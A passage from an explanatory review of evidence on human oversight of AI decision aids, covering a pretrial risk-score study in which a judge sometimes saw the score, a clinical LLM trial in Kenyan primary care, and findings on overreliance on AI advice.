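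The study has limits. It counts cash bail as the right decision whenever the person would have offended if released on a signature bond, even if cash bail wouldn't have prevented the offence. The same judge decided cases with and without the score, so anything the judge learned from the score could have influenced decisions made without it and hidden a benefit. The researchers restricted the data to first arrests partly to reduce that problem. They present the results, which are based on interim data, as an illustration of their method.

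### Did the judge overrule the right recommendations?

When the judge saw a recommendation of cash bail, they still granted a signature bond in 48% of cases, but they would have released 57% of these people without seeing the score. Supporters of human oversight hope that judges will override recommendations like these, because the score was too harsh. Oversight should be judged by whether seeing the score led the judge to change the decisions that needed changing.

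Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the score recommended cash bail and cases where it didn't. The score did not make the judge significantly better at telling who would stay out of trouble in either group. They conclude that the judge did not necessarily overrule the score in the right cases. The judge's independent view still helped a lot on average, because it kept many of the score's harsher recommendations from taking effect.

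In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, people who were better than the AI usually gained from its advice. Perhaps the score added little to what was already in the judge's file, since it used only age and criminal history. The researchers estimated that even the best simple rule for when to show the score, which was to show it only for people with several high risk scores, would reduce wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

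### From better decisions to better outcomes

Live trials of language models in medicine are only beginning. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes one with more than 9,600 patients at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so the benefit of better decisions could be hard to detect in those outcomes. The headline results compare care with and without the tool, so they don't show which form of advice works best.

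Wrong advice misleads people even when they could have answered correctly alone, and this laboratory finding has held up best among professionals. Explanations that don't reveal the right answer seem to protect clinicians no better than they protect crowd workers. The case for making people answer before they see the AI's advice is weaker than it appeared in the laboratory, at least when the AI is usually right and can read their answer. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and the dermatologists would have gained by following it more, so overreliance is not always the main danger.

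No one has yet run a comparable test of evidence-only assistance or selective automation on real patients or defendants. These trials also don't show whether a doctor who has used an accurate aid for a year still notices its rare mistakes. A hospital could study both questions by randomly varying what the aid displays from case to case, as the court in Dane County varied whether the judge saw the score.
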